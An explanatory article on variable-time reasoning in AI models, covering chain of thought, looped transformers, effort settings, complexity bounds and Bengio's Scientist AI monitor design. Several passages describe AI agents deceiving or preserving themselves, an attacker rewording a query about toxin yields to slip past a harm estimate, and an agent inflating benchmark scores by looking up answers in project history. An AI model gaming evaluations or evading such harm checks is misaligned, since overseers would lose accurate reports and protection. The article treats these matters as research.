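# Variable-time deliberation in AI models and the System 2 analogy

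## Quick answers, longer reasoning and the proposal to combine them

Most adults know without calculating that 2 × 2 is 4. For 17 × 24, they immediately know only that the answer is a few hundred, and that 12 or 90,000 would be absurd. They can find the exact answer in steps, by adding 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 to get 408. They need more time to do this, but no information beyond the question.

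An AI model can answer a question at once, or it can first spend extra computation on explanations, arguments or proofs. This extra work is called run-time deliberation, and it is a form of variable-time computation, meaning that the amount of computation can differ from one question to the next. Researchers often motivate it by comparing it to human thinking, which many psychologists divide into a fast, effortless "System 1" and a slow, effortful "System 2". Daniel Kahneman made those labels famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), which uses 17 × 24 as one of its opening examples.

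### How a model arrives at an answer

Almost all current AI models are neural networks. A neural network does a long series of arithmetic steps, arranged in layers, and its results depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network and changes those numbers slightly so that the outputs fit the examples better. Run time, also called inference time or test time, is when people use the trained model, normally with the numbers fixed.

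A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, and it yields one token (or, in a network that estimates probabilities, one estimate). To write a sentence, the model adds the new token to the text and runs the longer text through the layers again, repeating this until it stops.

A direct answer is one that a model gives without writing any reasoning first. Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the intermediate text that a model produces before its answer. If a model working out 17 × 24 first writes "17 × 20 = 340", the 340 becomes part of the input to every later forward pass, so the model can use it in later steps. Writing 500 tokens of reasoning also adds about 500 forward passes before the answer begins. Current models don't need written reasoning for 17 × 24, but they do for a long proof. Reasoning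 models are language models trained to write reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were early examples.

### Scientist AI and its probabilities

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed combining quick answers with longer reasoning as part of a larger design called Scientist AI, which would estimate probabilities and explain them but pursue no goals. They worry that AI agents, which plan and act by themselves, could come to deceive people or try to preserve themselves, and they argue that a system that only predicts is much safer. They want Scientist AI to help scientists with research, to check the actions that AI agents propose and block those too likely to do harm, and to help researchers build still more capable AI without relying on agents. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the work, founded the Montreal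 non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build it. According to Be Giant's article *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, which will first be used to check other AI systems.

The output of such a system is a conditional probability, the probability that one thing is true given another. For example, suppose it rains before 20 of 100 mornings in a garden, and the grass is wet on 18 of those 20. Dew or a sprinkler wets it on 12 others. The probability of wet grass given rain is then 18 out of 20, or 0.9, while the probability of rain given wet grass is 18 out of 30, or 0.6. Both are easy to calculate from a full record of the garden. Without one, Bengio and colleagues point out, estimating the probability of rain given wet grass is much harder, because it means weighing every other way the grass could have got wet, including causes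 the question doesn't mention. They propose training a neural network to approximate the result quickly, which they call an inference machine, using "inference" in the statistician's sense of working out probabilities from evidence.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a sample query in which the model receives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns a probability of 0.05. An ordinary language model also computes probabilities, but they are probabilities of the next token in a text, so a false sentence can get a high probability if people are likely to write it.

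We can check a system's calibration, the match between its stated probabilities and how often the predicted things turn out true, but we can't check the 0.05 against a single winter's day. About one in twenty of the statements to which a well-calibrated system gives 0.05 should be true. But a forecaster who said "0.2" every morning about rain in that garden would be perfectly calibrated over the 100 mornings and still wouldn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A good predictor also has to tell the rainy mornings from the dry ones, and extra reasoning might be worth the time if it helps with this.

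### The wording of the 2025 proposal

Bengio and colleagues begin their case for deliberation with the point that a network of finite size and finite training cannot compute the most accurate answer to every possible query. They describe its immediate output, without chain-of-thought reasoning, as an instantaneous "System 1" or intuitive response. Such responses, they write, are not always coherent, are prone to biases and are vulnerable to psychological manipulation, for instance by advertising, conspiracy theories and political demagogy. These are human failings, for which they cite Kahneman's book, so this step of the argument relies on evidence about human intuition rather than evidence about neural networks.

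Their remedy is to add a "variable-time component" to the calculation of probabilities at run time, "akin to 'System 2' abilities of human brains". The system can use the time to generate "explanations, arguments, and proofs", and they say this deliberation "will improve the inference machine's predictions". They are less definite about adding the component, which they say they *may* do. They offer no experiment to show that it will help, but support the claim partly by example and partly with the everyday observation that a good argument can improve one's confidence in a statement.

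One of the examples is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from DeepMind. Its neural networks could suggest promising moves immediately, but at run time the program also searched through possible continuations before choosing. The other is the chain-of-thought reasoning of OpenAI's models. Both show that a trained network can gain from more computation at run time. They are less helpful on calibration, because there is often nothing like the winner of a Go game or the correct answer to a mathematics problem to check a probability of harm against.

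Bengio and colleagues also sketch how to produce the explanations. They would train the generator with the objective of a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a method that trains a network to sample many different candidates in proportion to a score. The score would favour short explanations that make the probability estimate for the particular question less uncertain.

### What the extra time is for

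The simplest purpose of longer reasoning is to improve a probability estimate. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty that comes from a lack of data from computational uncertainty, which more calculation could remove without new evidence. Someone who thinks that 17 × 24 is "about 400" has computational uncertainty. The paper's example is a mathematical conjecture. The axioms may already settle whether it is true, but a network asked for an immediate verdict can return only a probability. A good proof sketch may justify much greater confidence.

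The other purpose is resistance to manipulated or unfamiliar inputs. A network can do well on questions like those in its training data and badly on others, and an attacker can exploit this by searching for a prompt that produces a harmful response. In a toy example from LawZero, a user submits the statement that certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 55 per cent chance that the statement is true and a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so it withholds the figure. An attacker would look for a wording of the query that brings the second estimate close to zero. If the system makes that estimate in a single quick response, one well-chosen wording might be enough.

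To counter this, Bengio and colleagues suggest two uses of the extra time. The system can look for conditions that an attacker might exploit and reject the query. They write that it may also be possible to repair the weak spot by generating explanations and made-up test cases around the suspicious query, choosing those that most reduce the uncertainty the attacker relied on, and revising the system's estimate accordingly. Developers already do something related in adversarial training, where they deliberately train a model on hostile inputs, but this repair would happen at run time, against one specific attack. Bengio and colleagues present it as a possibility and don't give a procedure. It also requires more of deliberation than the first purpose does, because the generated explanations have to be good where the network is weakest.

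### From the proposal to current models

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues compare particular parts of their design to human thinking. They liken a forward pass to System 1 because it is fast and intuitive but can be incoherent, and is brittle on inputs unlike the training data. For System 2 they now have a separate component, the Explainer, which proposes statements worth considering before the main network, the Predictor, settles on a probability. They describe System 2 as slow, sequential argument that a person could put into words, with the mutual consistency common in good science. This is a flattering description of deliberate thought, closer to a careful journal article than to most people's everyday reasoning. The paper is theoretical. It leaves the measurement of computational uncertainty to future work and lists efficient, well-calibrated approximation of the probabilities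 among the open problems.

Reasoning models already do something similar at large scale. Bengio (2025), in the October talk *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI*, listed "inference scaling", or spending more computation at run time, as a trend that companies were betting on, alongside notable advances in abstract reasoning, mathematics and science. According to a listing in AIAIAI.FYI's *Science*, a news tracker, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran used about 400 million tokens of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a single preprint about quantum gravity. That is about 300 million words at a common rule of thumb of three-quarters of a word per token, although the figure does not separate text the model read from text it wrote.

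The proposed design differs from these models in how it would evaluate reasoning. Bengio and colleagues grant that deliberation in o1 and o3 led to more coherent predictions, but they also want the explanations in Scientist AI to be internally coherent, as measured by the joint probability of their statements (the probability that all of them are true together). They would also measure how much an explanation reduces the uncertainty of the quick estimate. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, compare the part that generates arguments to the "thinking" of reasoning language models and accept that it may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments. Their safeguard is a separate, neutral estimator that evaluates the arguments, whereas in an ordinary reasoning model the same network writes the argument and then bases its answer on it.

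The first Scientist AI products do not exist yet, so most of the evidence about longer reasoning has to come from those ordinary models. Three questions are open. Why should more computation improve a prediction when no new evidence comes in? Does it do so in practice, and for which kinds of question? Is the comparison with human thinking sound, or mainly a convenient way to introduce the idea? A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others. Longer reasoning could improve forecasts even if psychologists abandoned the two-systems theory, and a model's reasoning could closely resemble human deliberation without improving its forecasts, since people also reason their way into wrong answers.

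## What variable-time computation is and who decides how long it runs

Someone who checks whether a number is prime by trying small divisors in order can stop at once with 222, which is even, but has to go as far as 13 with 221, which is 13 × 17. A language model that answers directly does the same amount of computation for "Is 221 prime?" as for "Is 222 prime?", because the two questions are equally long and pass through the same layers. Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to be able to spend longer on the harder question.

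A program runs in fixed time if the length of the input alone determines how much work it does. It runs in variable time if the amount of work can differ between two inputs of the same length, or between two runs on the same input. Trial division runs in variable time. So does a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering, since it might write ten tokens of reasoning for one answer and ten thousand for the next.

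Variable-time computation is older than reasoning models. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), Alex Graves let a network repeat its processing of each input a varying number of times. After every repetition, a small extra unit output a number between 0 and 1, and the network moved on to the next input once those numbers added up to almost 1. Graves slightly penalized each repetition during training, because nothing else encouraged the network to stop early. Some developers of reasoning models now penalize tokens during training in much the same way.

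### Three ways to add time

Longer written reasoning adds forward passes in sequence. In a network with 60 layers, a direct answer comes after 60 sequential layers of computation, but an answer that follows 500 tokens of written reasoning can depend on a sequence of about 30,000. Each pass produces thousands of intermediate numbers, but only the single token the model chooses enters the first layer of the next pass.

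A developer can also run several attempts in parallel and take the most common answer. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, the majority of five attempts will be right about 68 per cent of the time. If the model is right only 40 per cent of the time, the same vote lowers its accuracy to about 32 per cent. Voting doesn't lengthen any of the attempts, so it can't complete a calculation that is too long for every one of them.

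The remaining way is to send the intermediate numbers through the same layers again before choosing a token. Networks that do this are called looped models. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes one that runs its middle layers three times for every token. Twelve of its 24 layers are in the loop, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), so each token goes through 48 layers of computation. Every token gets the same three passes, however hard it is. The loop in the released model therefore adds a fixed amount of computation per token, and only the length of the written reasoning varies.

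Thinking Machines also released a research version in which the number of passes can change. On a benchmark of serial reasoning, it kept improving up to ten passes, twice as many as it used in training. Extra passes didn't help on tests of factual knowledge. This illustrates computational uncertainty, since repeating a layer can work out more of what follows from the facts stored in the network but can't add new ones.

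Looping makes the number of tokens a poor measure of computation. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Inkling 2 Mini wrote about 38 per cent more tokens than Qwen3.8 27B, a larger model with the same overall score, but by a rough estimate used about 2.8 times less computation. Looping also hides some of the work, because people can't read the numbers inside the loop as they can read written steps. Thinking Machines found that the research version's written reasoning got shorter with more passes but stayed legible.

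### Why one pass runs out of steps

Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup in position 3. Someone swaps the cups in positions 3 and 1, then 1 and 4, then 2 and 5, then 4 and 2. A model can keep track by writing down where the ball is after each swap: 1, 4, 4, 2. Working out each entry takes only the previous entry and the next swap. For n swaps the model writes n short entries, and no single pass has to do more than one easy step.

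A network that answers directly must process all n swaps in a fixed number of layers. Two neighbouring swaps are equivalent to one rearrangement of the cups, so the network could combine all the neighbouring pairs at once, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This reduces 1,024 swaps to a single rearrangement in ten rounds. But doubling the length of the list adds another round, while the number of layers stays the same.

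The theorems about this concern transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models. In each layer of a transformer, every position in the text collects information from itself and earlier positions and processes it. All positions do this at the same time, so a transformer is a parallel computer that works in a fixed number of rounds. Theorists therefore compare it to a circuit whose depth (the longest path from input to output) stays the same however long the input is. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, if the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length.

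*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of steps it writes, for an input of length n.

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems solvable with a tiny working memory, of size about log n |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can do, including the cups, but nothing that takes much more than n² time on an ordinary computer |
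| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time up to a fixed power of n (the class P) |

The first row comes from earlier work, and the August 2026 survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) still places essentially all known results without written steps inside TC⁰. The others follow mostly from one pair of bounds. If TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) solves in about t steps, and CoT(t) the set that a transformer solves with about t written steps, then

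TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²),

where the right-hand side ignores logarithmic factors. So t written steps are enough to imitate t steps of a computer, and a computer can imitate the transformer with at most a squared amount of time. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) takes the same two bounds as its starting point.

To prove the left-hand bound, theorists build a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, one step per token. Each token records the machine's current state, what it has just written on its tape and which way it has moved. The next pass adds up all the past movements to find the machine's current position on the tape, looks up what was last written there, and works out the following step. The construction needs a slightly idealised transformer. For example, each attention head (the part of a layer that collects information) must divide its attention exactly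 equally among the positions it selects.

The second row of the table is the least intuitive. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains why a very short chain adds so little. A chain of ten yes-or-no tokens has only 1,024 versions. A parallel machine can try them all at once and keep the one in which every token follows from those before it, so it gains little from writing the chain down. But a chain of n tokens has 2ⁿ versions, and trying them all soon becomes impractical as the chain grows.

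Li and colleagues proved a version of the main result using circuits instead of Turing machines. A transformer with T written steps can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can, for any T up to a fixed power of n. It computes one gate per token by looking up the gate's two input values, in the question or in the tokens already written, and writing down the output. That output re-enters at the first layer, so the transformer can use all its layers again for the next gate, and the circuit's depth doesn't matter.

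### The conjecture behind the theorems

The claim that a single pass of a fixed-depth network fails on long enough lists of swaps holds only if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. Most complexity theorists believe that it is, but Merrill and Sabharwal had to assume it, as did Li and colleagues. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth may grow like log n, as it must to combine the swaps in pairs. David Barrington's 1986 theorem implies that with five or more cups, tracking the swaps is as hard as any problem in NC¹. With three or four cups, a parallel shortcut stays inside TC⁰.

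That TC⁰ and NC¹ are different still seems to be a conjecture. In November 2026, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of a famous separation, VP ≠ VNP, which Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) called the field's most important result of the year so far. The proof concerns circuits that compute polynomials by adding and multiplying, and it shows that one polynomial, the permanent, needs more gates than any fixed power of its size. This doesn't separate TC⁰ from NC¹.

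The conjecture isn't needed for networks that round numbers to a fixed number of digits after each operation, as actual hardware does. Li and colleagues showed that without written steps, a transformer of this kind can solve only problems in AC⁰, a class like TC⁰ but without majority gates. AC⁰ circuits provably can't tell whether a long string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. If each 1 swaps the first two cups and each 0 leaves them alone, finding the ball is the same problem, so such a network fails on long lists even with two cups. It succeeds with about n written steps.

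These theorems concern lists that grow without limit, so they have little bearing on lists of ordinary length. Combining swaps in pairs takes ten rounds for 1,024 swaps and twenty for about a million, so a network with several dozen layers may well be deep enough for any list a person would type. If it fails on thirty swaps, a more likely reason than lack of depth is that training didn't find the parallel method. For a transformer with written steps, the theorems likewise show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

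Li and colleagues tested what transformers learn in practice by training small ones from scratch on a problem very like the cups. The network reads a series of rearrangements of five objects and gives the combined result. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20 per cent, the same as guessing a number from one to five. Written steps might have helped only because they added every intermediate result to the training data, so the researchers trained another version to predict the same results without writing them down and rereading them. Only the version that could write and reread them did well. In another task, repeatedly squaring a number and taking the remainder each time, one layer was enough once the network could write its steps.

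### Extra computation without meaningful text

If written reasoning helps because it adds computation, a row of meaningless symbols might help too. Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) by training small transformers on puzzles such as 3SUM, which asks whether any three items in a list add up to zero. With a row of dots between the question and the answer, the transformers solved versions of the puzzles that they failed when they had to answer immediately. But they were hard to train, and they learned to use the dots only with examples that spelled out suitable intermediate steps.

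A dot can help because it adds a position to the text, and the network computes something at every position in every layer. 3SUM suits this well because a long list contains many triples and each can be checked independently, so the network can spread the checks over the dots. But the next symbol is always a dot, whatever the network has worked out, so no intermediate result goes back to the first layer. The dots make the network wider but not deeper, and unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, no reasonable number of them will let it follow five cups through an arbitrarily long list of swaps.

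Ordinary language models without such training may not benefit at all. In a 2022 experiment by Jason Wei and colleagues, a model prompted to write dots in place of its reasoning did no better than when it answered directly. Li and colleagues see this as support for their account. The dots show that written reasoning does at least two separable things. It gives the network more room to compute, which doesn't require meaningful tokens, and it carries results forward, which requires tokens that depend on those results. Neither guarantees an honest explanation, since even a token that carries a result forward could do so in a form that a human reader would misunderstand.

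### Stopping by habit, by setting or by cost

A reasoning model stops reasoning when it produces a special end token. It can produce that token at any pass, and training determines when the token becomes likely. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes how this worked for DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model with a published training method. The developers rewarded the model for correct final answers to mathematics and programming problems, and for the right format, but didn't grade its reasoning. The model developed the habit of going back over its mistakes and correcting them because this led to more correct answers.

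These habits don't always match the difficulty of the question. A task made of two independent parts should take about as much reasoning as doing each part separately. In the study covered by The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*, every model departed from this by a wide margin, including two with special mechanisms for controlling reasoning length. The researchers then fine-tuned models on examples where the lengths added up, and the models' accuracy rose too.

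The user can influence the length through the reasoning-effort setting. In OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models, this is a line of text before the conversation that sets the effort to low, medium or high. Raschka expects that GPT-5.6, which has five or six settings, works similarly, although OpenAI hasn't published the details. The line would have little effect on a model that hadn't been trained to follow it. Developers can train a model to do so with example answers of the desired length for each setting, or with a reward that penalizes long answers more at low effort than at high effort.

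Thinking Machines took the second approach for its earlier Inkling model, where effort is a number e between 0 and 1. It hasn't published the exact formula, but Raschka's reconstruction amounts to

reward = quality of the answer − λ(e) × number of tokens,

where λ(e) is a price per token that falls as the effort rises. Suppose that a correct answer is worth 1 and the price is 0.00001. Another 1,000 tokens then cost 0.01, so they are worth writing if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than one percentage point. At ten times the price they would have to raise it by ten points.

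Moonshot used a harsher penalty to train Kimi K3. On simple tasks with checkable answers, a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, but any answer over its token budget earned −1, so a model near its limit scores better by guessing than by continuing. Moonshot trained nine specialist models, one for each combination of three effort levels and three kinds of task, and then trained a single model to imitate them all.

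These are learned tendencies, and none of them enforces a hard limit. That has to come from software outside the model, which counts the tokens, ends the reasoning when the budget runs out and makes the model answer. Nvidia prepared Nemotron 3 Ultra for this by cutting reasoning off at random points in some training examples and keeping the original final answers. Qwen3 can also answer from unfinished reasoning, though according to Raschka its developers didn't train it specifically to do so.

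There is also a classical answer to the question of when to stop, which Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). They treat a computation as an action with costs and benefits. Let a₀ be the choice that looks best now, and let a_c be the choice that will look best after some further computation c. The net value of the computation is then

V(c) = E[U(a_c) − U(a₀)] − C(c),

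where U is how good each choice looks in the light of the computation, E is the average over its possible results, and C(c) is the cost of the time. The rule is to continue as long as some available computation has a positive net value, and otherwise to act.

For example, a builder has a bid ready that has an 80 per cent chance of earning $20,000 and a 20 per cent chance of losing $30,000 because of an arithmetic slip, so submitting it is worth $10,000 on average. Checking the sums takes an hour, worth $1,000. If a check always finds the slip, the builder can withdraw a bad bid, and the average rises to $16,000. The check is therefore worth $6,000 − $1,000 = $5,000. If a second check had only a 2 per cent chance of finding another slip of the same size, it would save $600 on average and still cost $1,000, so the builder should stop. Under this rule, a computation that can't change the decision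 is worth nothing, however much it adds to the builder's confidence.

Nobody knows the expected gain from more computation in advance, and estimating it takes computation too. Russell and Wefald simplified the estimate by looking only one step ahead, which can stop a program too early when two more steps would change its choice but neither would alone. Another approximation is a per-token penalty in training, which pushes the model towards stopping when more tokens no longer seem worth the penalty, but the developer sets that penalty before anyone knows what a particular question is about. For a system that is supposed to block dangerous actions, the value of an extra minute depends on how bad the action could be, which a general effort setting doesn't take into account.

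### Higher effort and lost tasks

At a higher effort setting, a model usually solves more tasks in total, but it often fails some that it solved at lower effort. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in tests of eight models on mathematics problems, science questions and two sets of programming and computer tasks. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from "high" to "extra high" effort on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved at "high".

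That doesn't establish that the extra reasoning did any harm. Each of these agent tasks ran only once per setting, and a model that succeeds 80 per cent of the time at both settings will succeed at the first and fail at the second in 16 per cent of cases. To check this, Sun and colleagues ran another set of programming tasks four times and found that the reversals occurred about as often as chance would predict. Still, a user who pays for more effort isn't guaranteed to solve every task that a cheaper run would have solved.

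On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Turning reasoning off wasn't always cheaper, because an agent can compensate by taking more actions. On tasks it could solve either way, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 model calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and running it without reasoning cost more than four times as much.

More effort also changed what the agents did. In one programming benchmark, the project's history contained the correct repair, and GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up on 16 per cent of tasks at low effort and 75 per cent at extra high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra high effort fell from 77 to 59 per cent, so part of the apparent benefit of longer thinking came from looking up the answer more often.

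Other experiments give stronger evidence that more effort can hurt. *CaveBench* (2026) contains questions about physical apparatus shown in images. On the same 200 questions, going from low to high effort raised the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5 to 74 per cent but lowered that of Google's Gemini from 15.5 to 8 per cent. More effort may hurt because the model uses more details of the image in its reasoning, and misreading one can cause errors in later steps.

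In *LOLPlay* (2026), models play the video game League of Legends, which continues while they reason. OpenAI's Astra completed nine of 36 tasks at low effort, nine at medium and six at high, while its response time more than doubled from low to high. The numbers are small, but none of the three models tested completed more tasks at high effort than at low. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) tested Kimi K3 at four effort levels and also found that more reasoning didn't always raise the success rate.

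Sun and colleagues propose starting at the lowest effort and repeating the task at the highest only if the first answer fails a check. For every model and benchmark, this did at least as well as always using the highest effort, with a median saving of 25 per cent on the mathematics problems and 41.5 per cent on the science questions. The comparison slightly favours their method, since it allows a second attempt and relies on an accurate check of whether the first answer is right. When the models chose the effort themselves from a description of the task, they did not do consistently better than random choice. A forecast of whether an action will cause harm usually can't be checked this way at the time, so a system like Scientist AI would have to decide how long to think without being told whether its first answer was wrong.

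### Improvement beyond the training range

A model that benefits from more reasoning may stop improving once its reasoning runs longer than it did in training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) calls improvement past that point "compute extrapolation". If a model never wrote more than 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task in training, a million tokens at run time might be no better than 100,000. Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had this limit, and that companies began to overcome it only in the year before November 2026, perhaps only in some domains.

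Tillman defines the limit N so that 99 per cent of the training computation went to tasks that each used at most N, because a few unusually long training tasks would otherwise distort the comparison. Two numbers describe performance beyond N. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope is the actual gain beyond N divided by the gain predicted by extending the earlier trend. If a model scores 60 per cent at N and 70 per cent at ten times N, where the trend predicts 80, the slope there is 0.5.

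People outside the companies usually can't measure either number, because they don't know how much computation each task used in training. Looped models are an exception when their developers publish the number of loops. The research version of Inkling 2 Mini was trained with five passes and improved up to ten, so its ceiling on that one benchmark is at least two if computation is measured in passes. Much larger multiples may be possible on narrow puzzles. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Liu, 2026) describes a tiny looped network that continued to improve on very hard Sudoku puzzles beyond 20,000 effective steps.

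In ordinary looped networks, Liu observed "latent overthinking", in which later passes overwrote correct intermediate deductions and sometimes undid a finished solution. The redesigned network learns which earlier results to keep and how much of each update to accept. Sudoku gives it many results to keep, since a correctly filled square stays correct. Tillman expects high ceilings where incremental progress is easy to recognise, as in mathematics and computer security, and lower ones where it isn't. Progress is probably harder to recognise when estimating harm.

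## How more thinking improves a prediction when no new evidence arrives

The standard rules of probability don't allow for changing one's mind just by thinking. They require a probability of 1 for every statement that follows logically from what a person already knows, and 0 for every statement that contradicts it. Anyone who knows how multiplication works should therefore give "221 is prime" a probability of 0 before working out that 221 is 13 × 17. Neither people nor neural networks can do this. A sensible first guess might be 0.4, which a minute of trial division lowers to 0 without any new evidence.

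The doubt that disappears in such cases is computational uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues introduce the term in their 2025 proposal when discussing training. Their network would learn partly from synthetic examples that the system generates from its own theories of the world, so developers could reduce its errors by generating more examples, without observing anything new. They also use the term for the weak spots that an attacker exploits at run time. Computation can therefore reduce this uncertainty before or after a question arrives.

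Some uncertainty remains however long anyone calculates. If it rained before 20 of 100 mornings and the record contains nothing else, no calculation will turn 0.2 into a firm yes or no for tomorrow. But the question of whether the record supports 0.2 or some other figure has a definite answer. Bengio and colleagues rely on this in the 2026 paper, where the Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by starting with a prior (an initial weighting of possible theories) and updating it on all the data. The prior and the data fix the posterior, even if nobody has enough computing power to calculate it. A statement such as "the posterior probability of harm is below 1 per cent" is therefore either true or false, and any doubt about it comes from incomplete calculation.

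### A bet on a digit of π

The statistician Leonard Savage described the difficulty in 1967 with a bet on a distant digit of π. To obey the theory, the bettor would have to calculate the digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a weaker standard the same year in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. Under it, a person's probabilities have to respect only the logical connections that the person knows about. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit can then reasonably give each of the ten possibilities a probability of 0.1, and change these probabilities after calculating it.

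In a 1977 paper on computer chess, the statistician I. J. Good gave the name "dynamic probability" to a probability that can change through thinking alone. Chess suits the idea because both players see the whole board, and every position is already a win, a loss or a draw under perfect play. A player can still judge a position 70 per cent likely to be won, then revise that estimate after ten minutes of analysis. AlphaGo's run-time search similarly revises its estimates of Go positions.

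Hacking and Good justify changing a probability by thinking alone, but we need a further argument to explain why the new probability should be more accurate.

### Information that a limited reader can use

In Claude Shannon's information theory, the mutual information I(X;Y) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, so for any function t,

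I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

This is the data processing inequality, and it seems to rule out any benefit from deliberation, since whatever a model writes about a question is computed from the question and the numbers already in the network. But the inequality also implies that decrypting an intercepted message tells a spy nothing new. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use decryption to argue for a different measure. They restrict the reader to a family V of prediction rules. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise that any rule in the family can achieve when it sees X, where the surprise at an outcome with predicted probability p is −log p. H_V(Y) is the same without X, and the usable information is

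I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible rule, this is Shannon's measure again. With a smaller family, processing X can raise it.

For example, suppose half the numbers in a list are prime, and the last digit gives no clue to which ones. A reader who can look only at the last digit can do no better than assign each number a 0.5 probability of being prime, so the usable information is zero. If a computer then appends a 1 to every prime and a 0 to every other number, the same reader can classify the whole list correctly, and the usable information rises to 1 bit per number. Shannon's measure is 1 bit per number both before and after, because each original number already determined whether it was prime.

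Xu and colleagues write that computation can "create" usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) says more carefully that processing creates no new information but makes existing information more usable. Written reasoning resembles the appended digit because it puts an intermediate result where the next forward pass can easily use it, except that the network has to work out the result itself. Many passes can carry out more prediction rules than one pass can, and Xu and colleagues show that enlarging the family of rules never raises the lowest achievable surprise. But this applies to the best rule in each family, and training may find a worse one.

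The definition also requires that the reader be able to ignore X, so usable information can't be negative on average, though it can be in a single case, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out. If a predictor gives the true answer a probability of 0.5 without a clue and 0.1 with it, the clue is worth about −2.3 bits. Reasoning can therefore help over a set of questions and still make the prediction worse on one of them. *Think or Not?* (2025) applies a similar idea within a single answer by dividing a model's written reasoning into steps and estimating the information gained at each.

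### A conjecture, a lemma and four probabilities

One way to turn computation into a better probability is to introduce a latent variable, a statement that isn't in the question but would help to settle it. For a question x, a possible answer y and a latent statement z,

P(y|x) = Σ P(z|x) P(y|x,z),

where the sum runs over the possible values of z, here true and false.

Suppose that y is a mathematical conjecture and z is a lemma, an intermediate result that would make the conjecture easier to prove. Asked directly, a network gives the conjecture a probability of 0.60. Asked about the parts, it gives the lemma 0.9, and it gives the conjecture 0.95 if the lemma is true and 0.2 if it is false. The formula then yields

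0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875.

These four answers contradict each other. If 0.60 and the two conditional figures were right, the lemma's probability would have to be about 0.53. An ideal reasoner's answers are consistent, and working through any lemma gives it the same figure it started with, so this kind of deliberation can help a network only because the network's answers are inconsistent.

The formula doesn't show which of the answers is wrong, so replacing 0.60 with 0.875 is an improvement only if the network estimates the parts more accurately than the whole. Suppose that when the lemma is true, conjectures in the same position turn out true half the time, so the network should have used 0.5 instead of 0.95. The right answer is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.47. The direct estimate was too high by 0.13 and the deliberate one is too high by 0.405, so thinking has roughly tripled the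 error. The mistake has a large effect because it concerns the likely case, which has a weight of 0.9. The same mistake about the unlikely case, where the lemma is false, would have moved the answer by only 0.045.

With one lemma, a program can compute the sum exactly. With 20 statements that can each be true or false, there are more than a million combinations, so it has to sample. In the one-lemma example, it would draw "true" for the lemma with probability 0.9 and "false" otherwise, record the conjecture's probability given that draw, and repeat. Each draw gives either 0.95 or 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.225 around the mean of 0.875. The mean of 25 independent draws has a standard deviation of 0.045, and halving that takes 100 draws. If the network's 0.95 is wrong, more draws only bring the average closer to a wrong figure.

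When an ordinary reasoning model writes "the lemma holds" and continues from there, it has in effect taken a single draw. It will usually give a final probability of 0.95, which is overconfident even by its own estimates, because it has treated a guess as a fact.

Accounting for rare outcomes takes many more draws. If an action is harmful only in a situation with a probability of 1 per cent, a set of 25 draws will miss that situation about 78 per cent of the time, and the average will not reflect the harm. A system that checks actions for harm would have to look for such cases deliberately and weight them by their probability.

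### Facts that never appeared together

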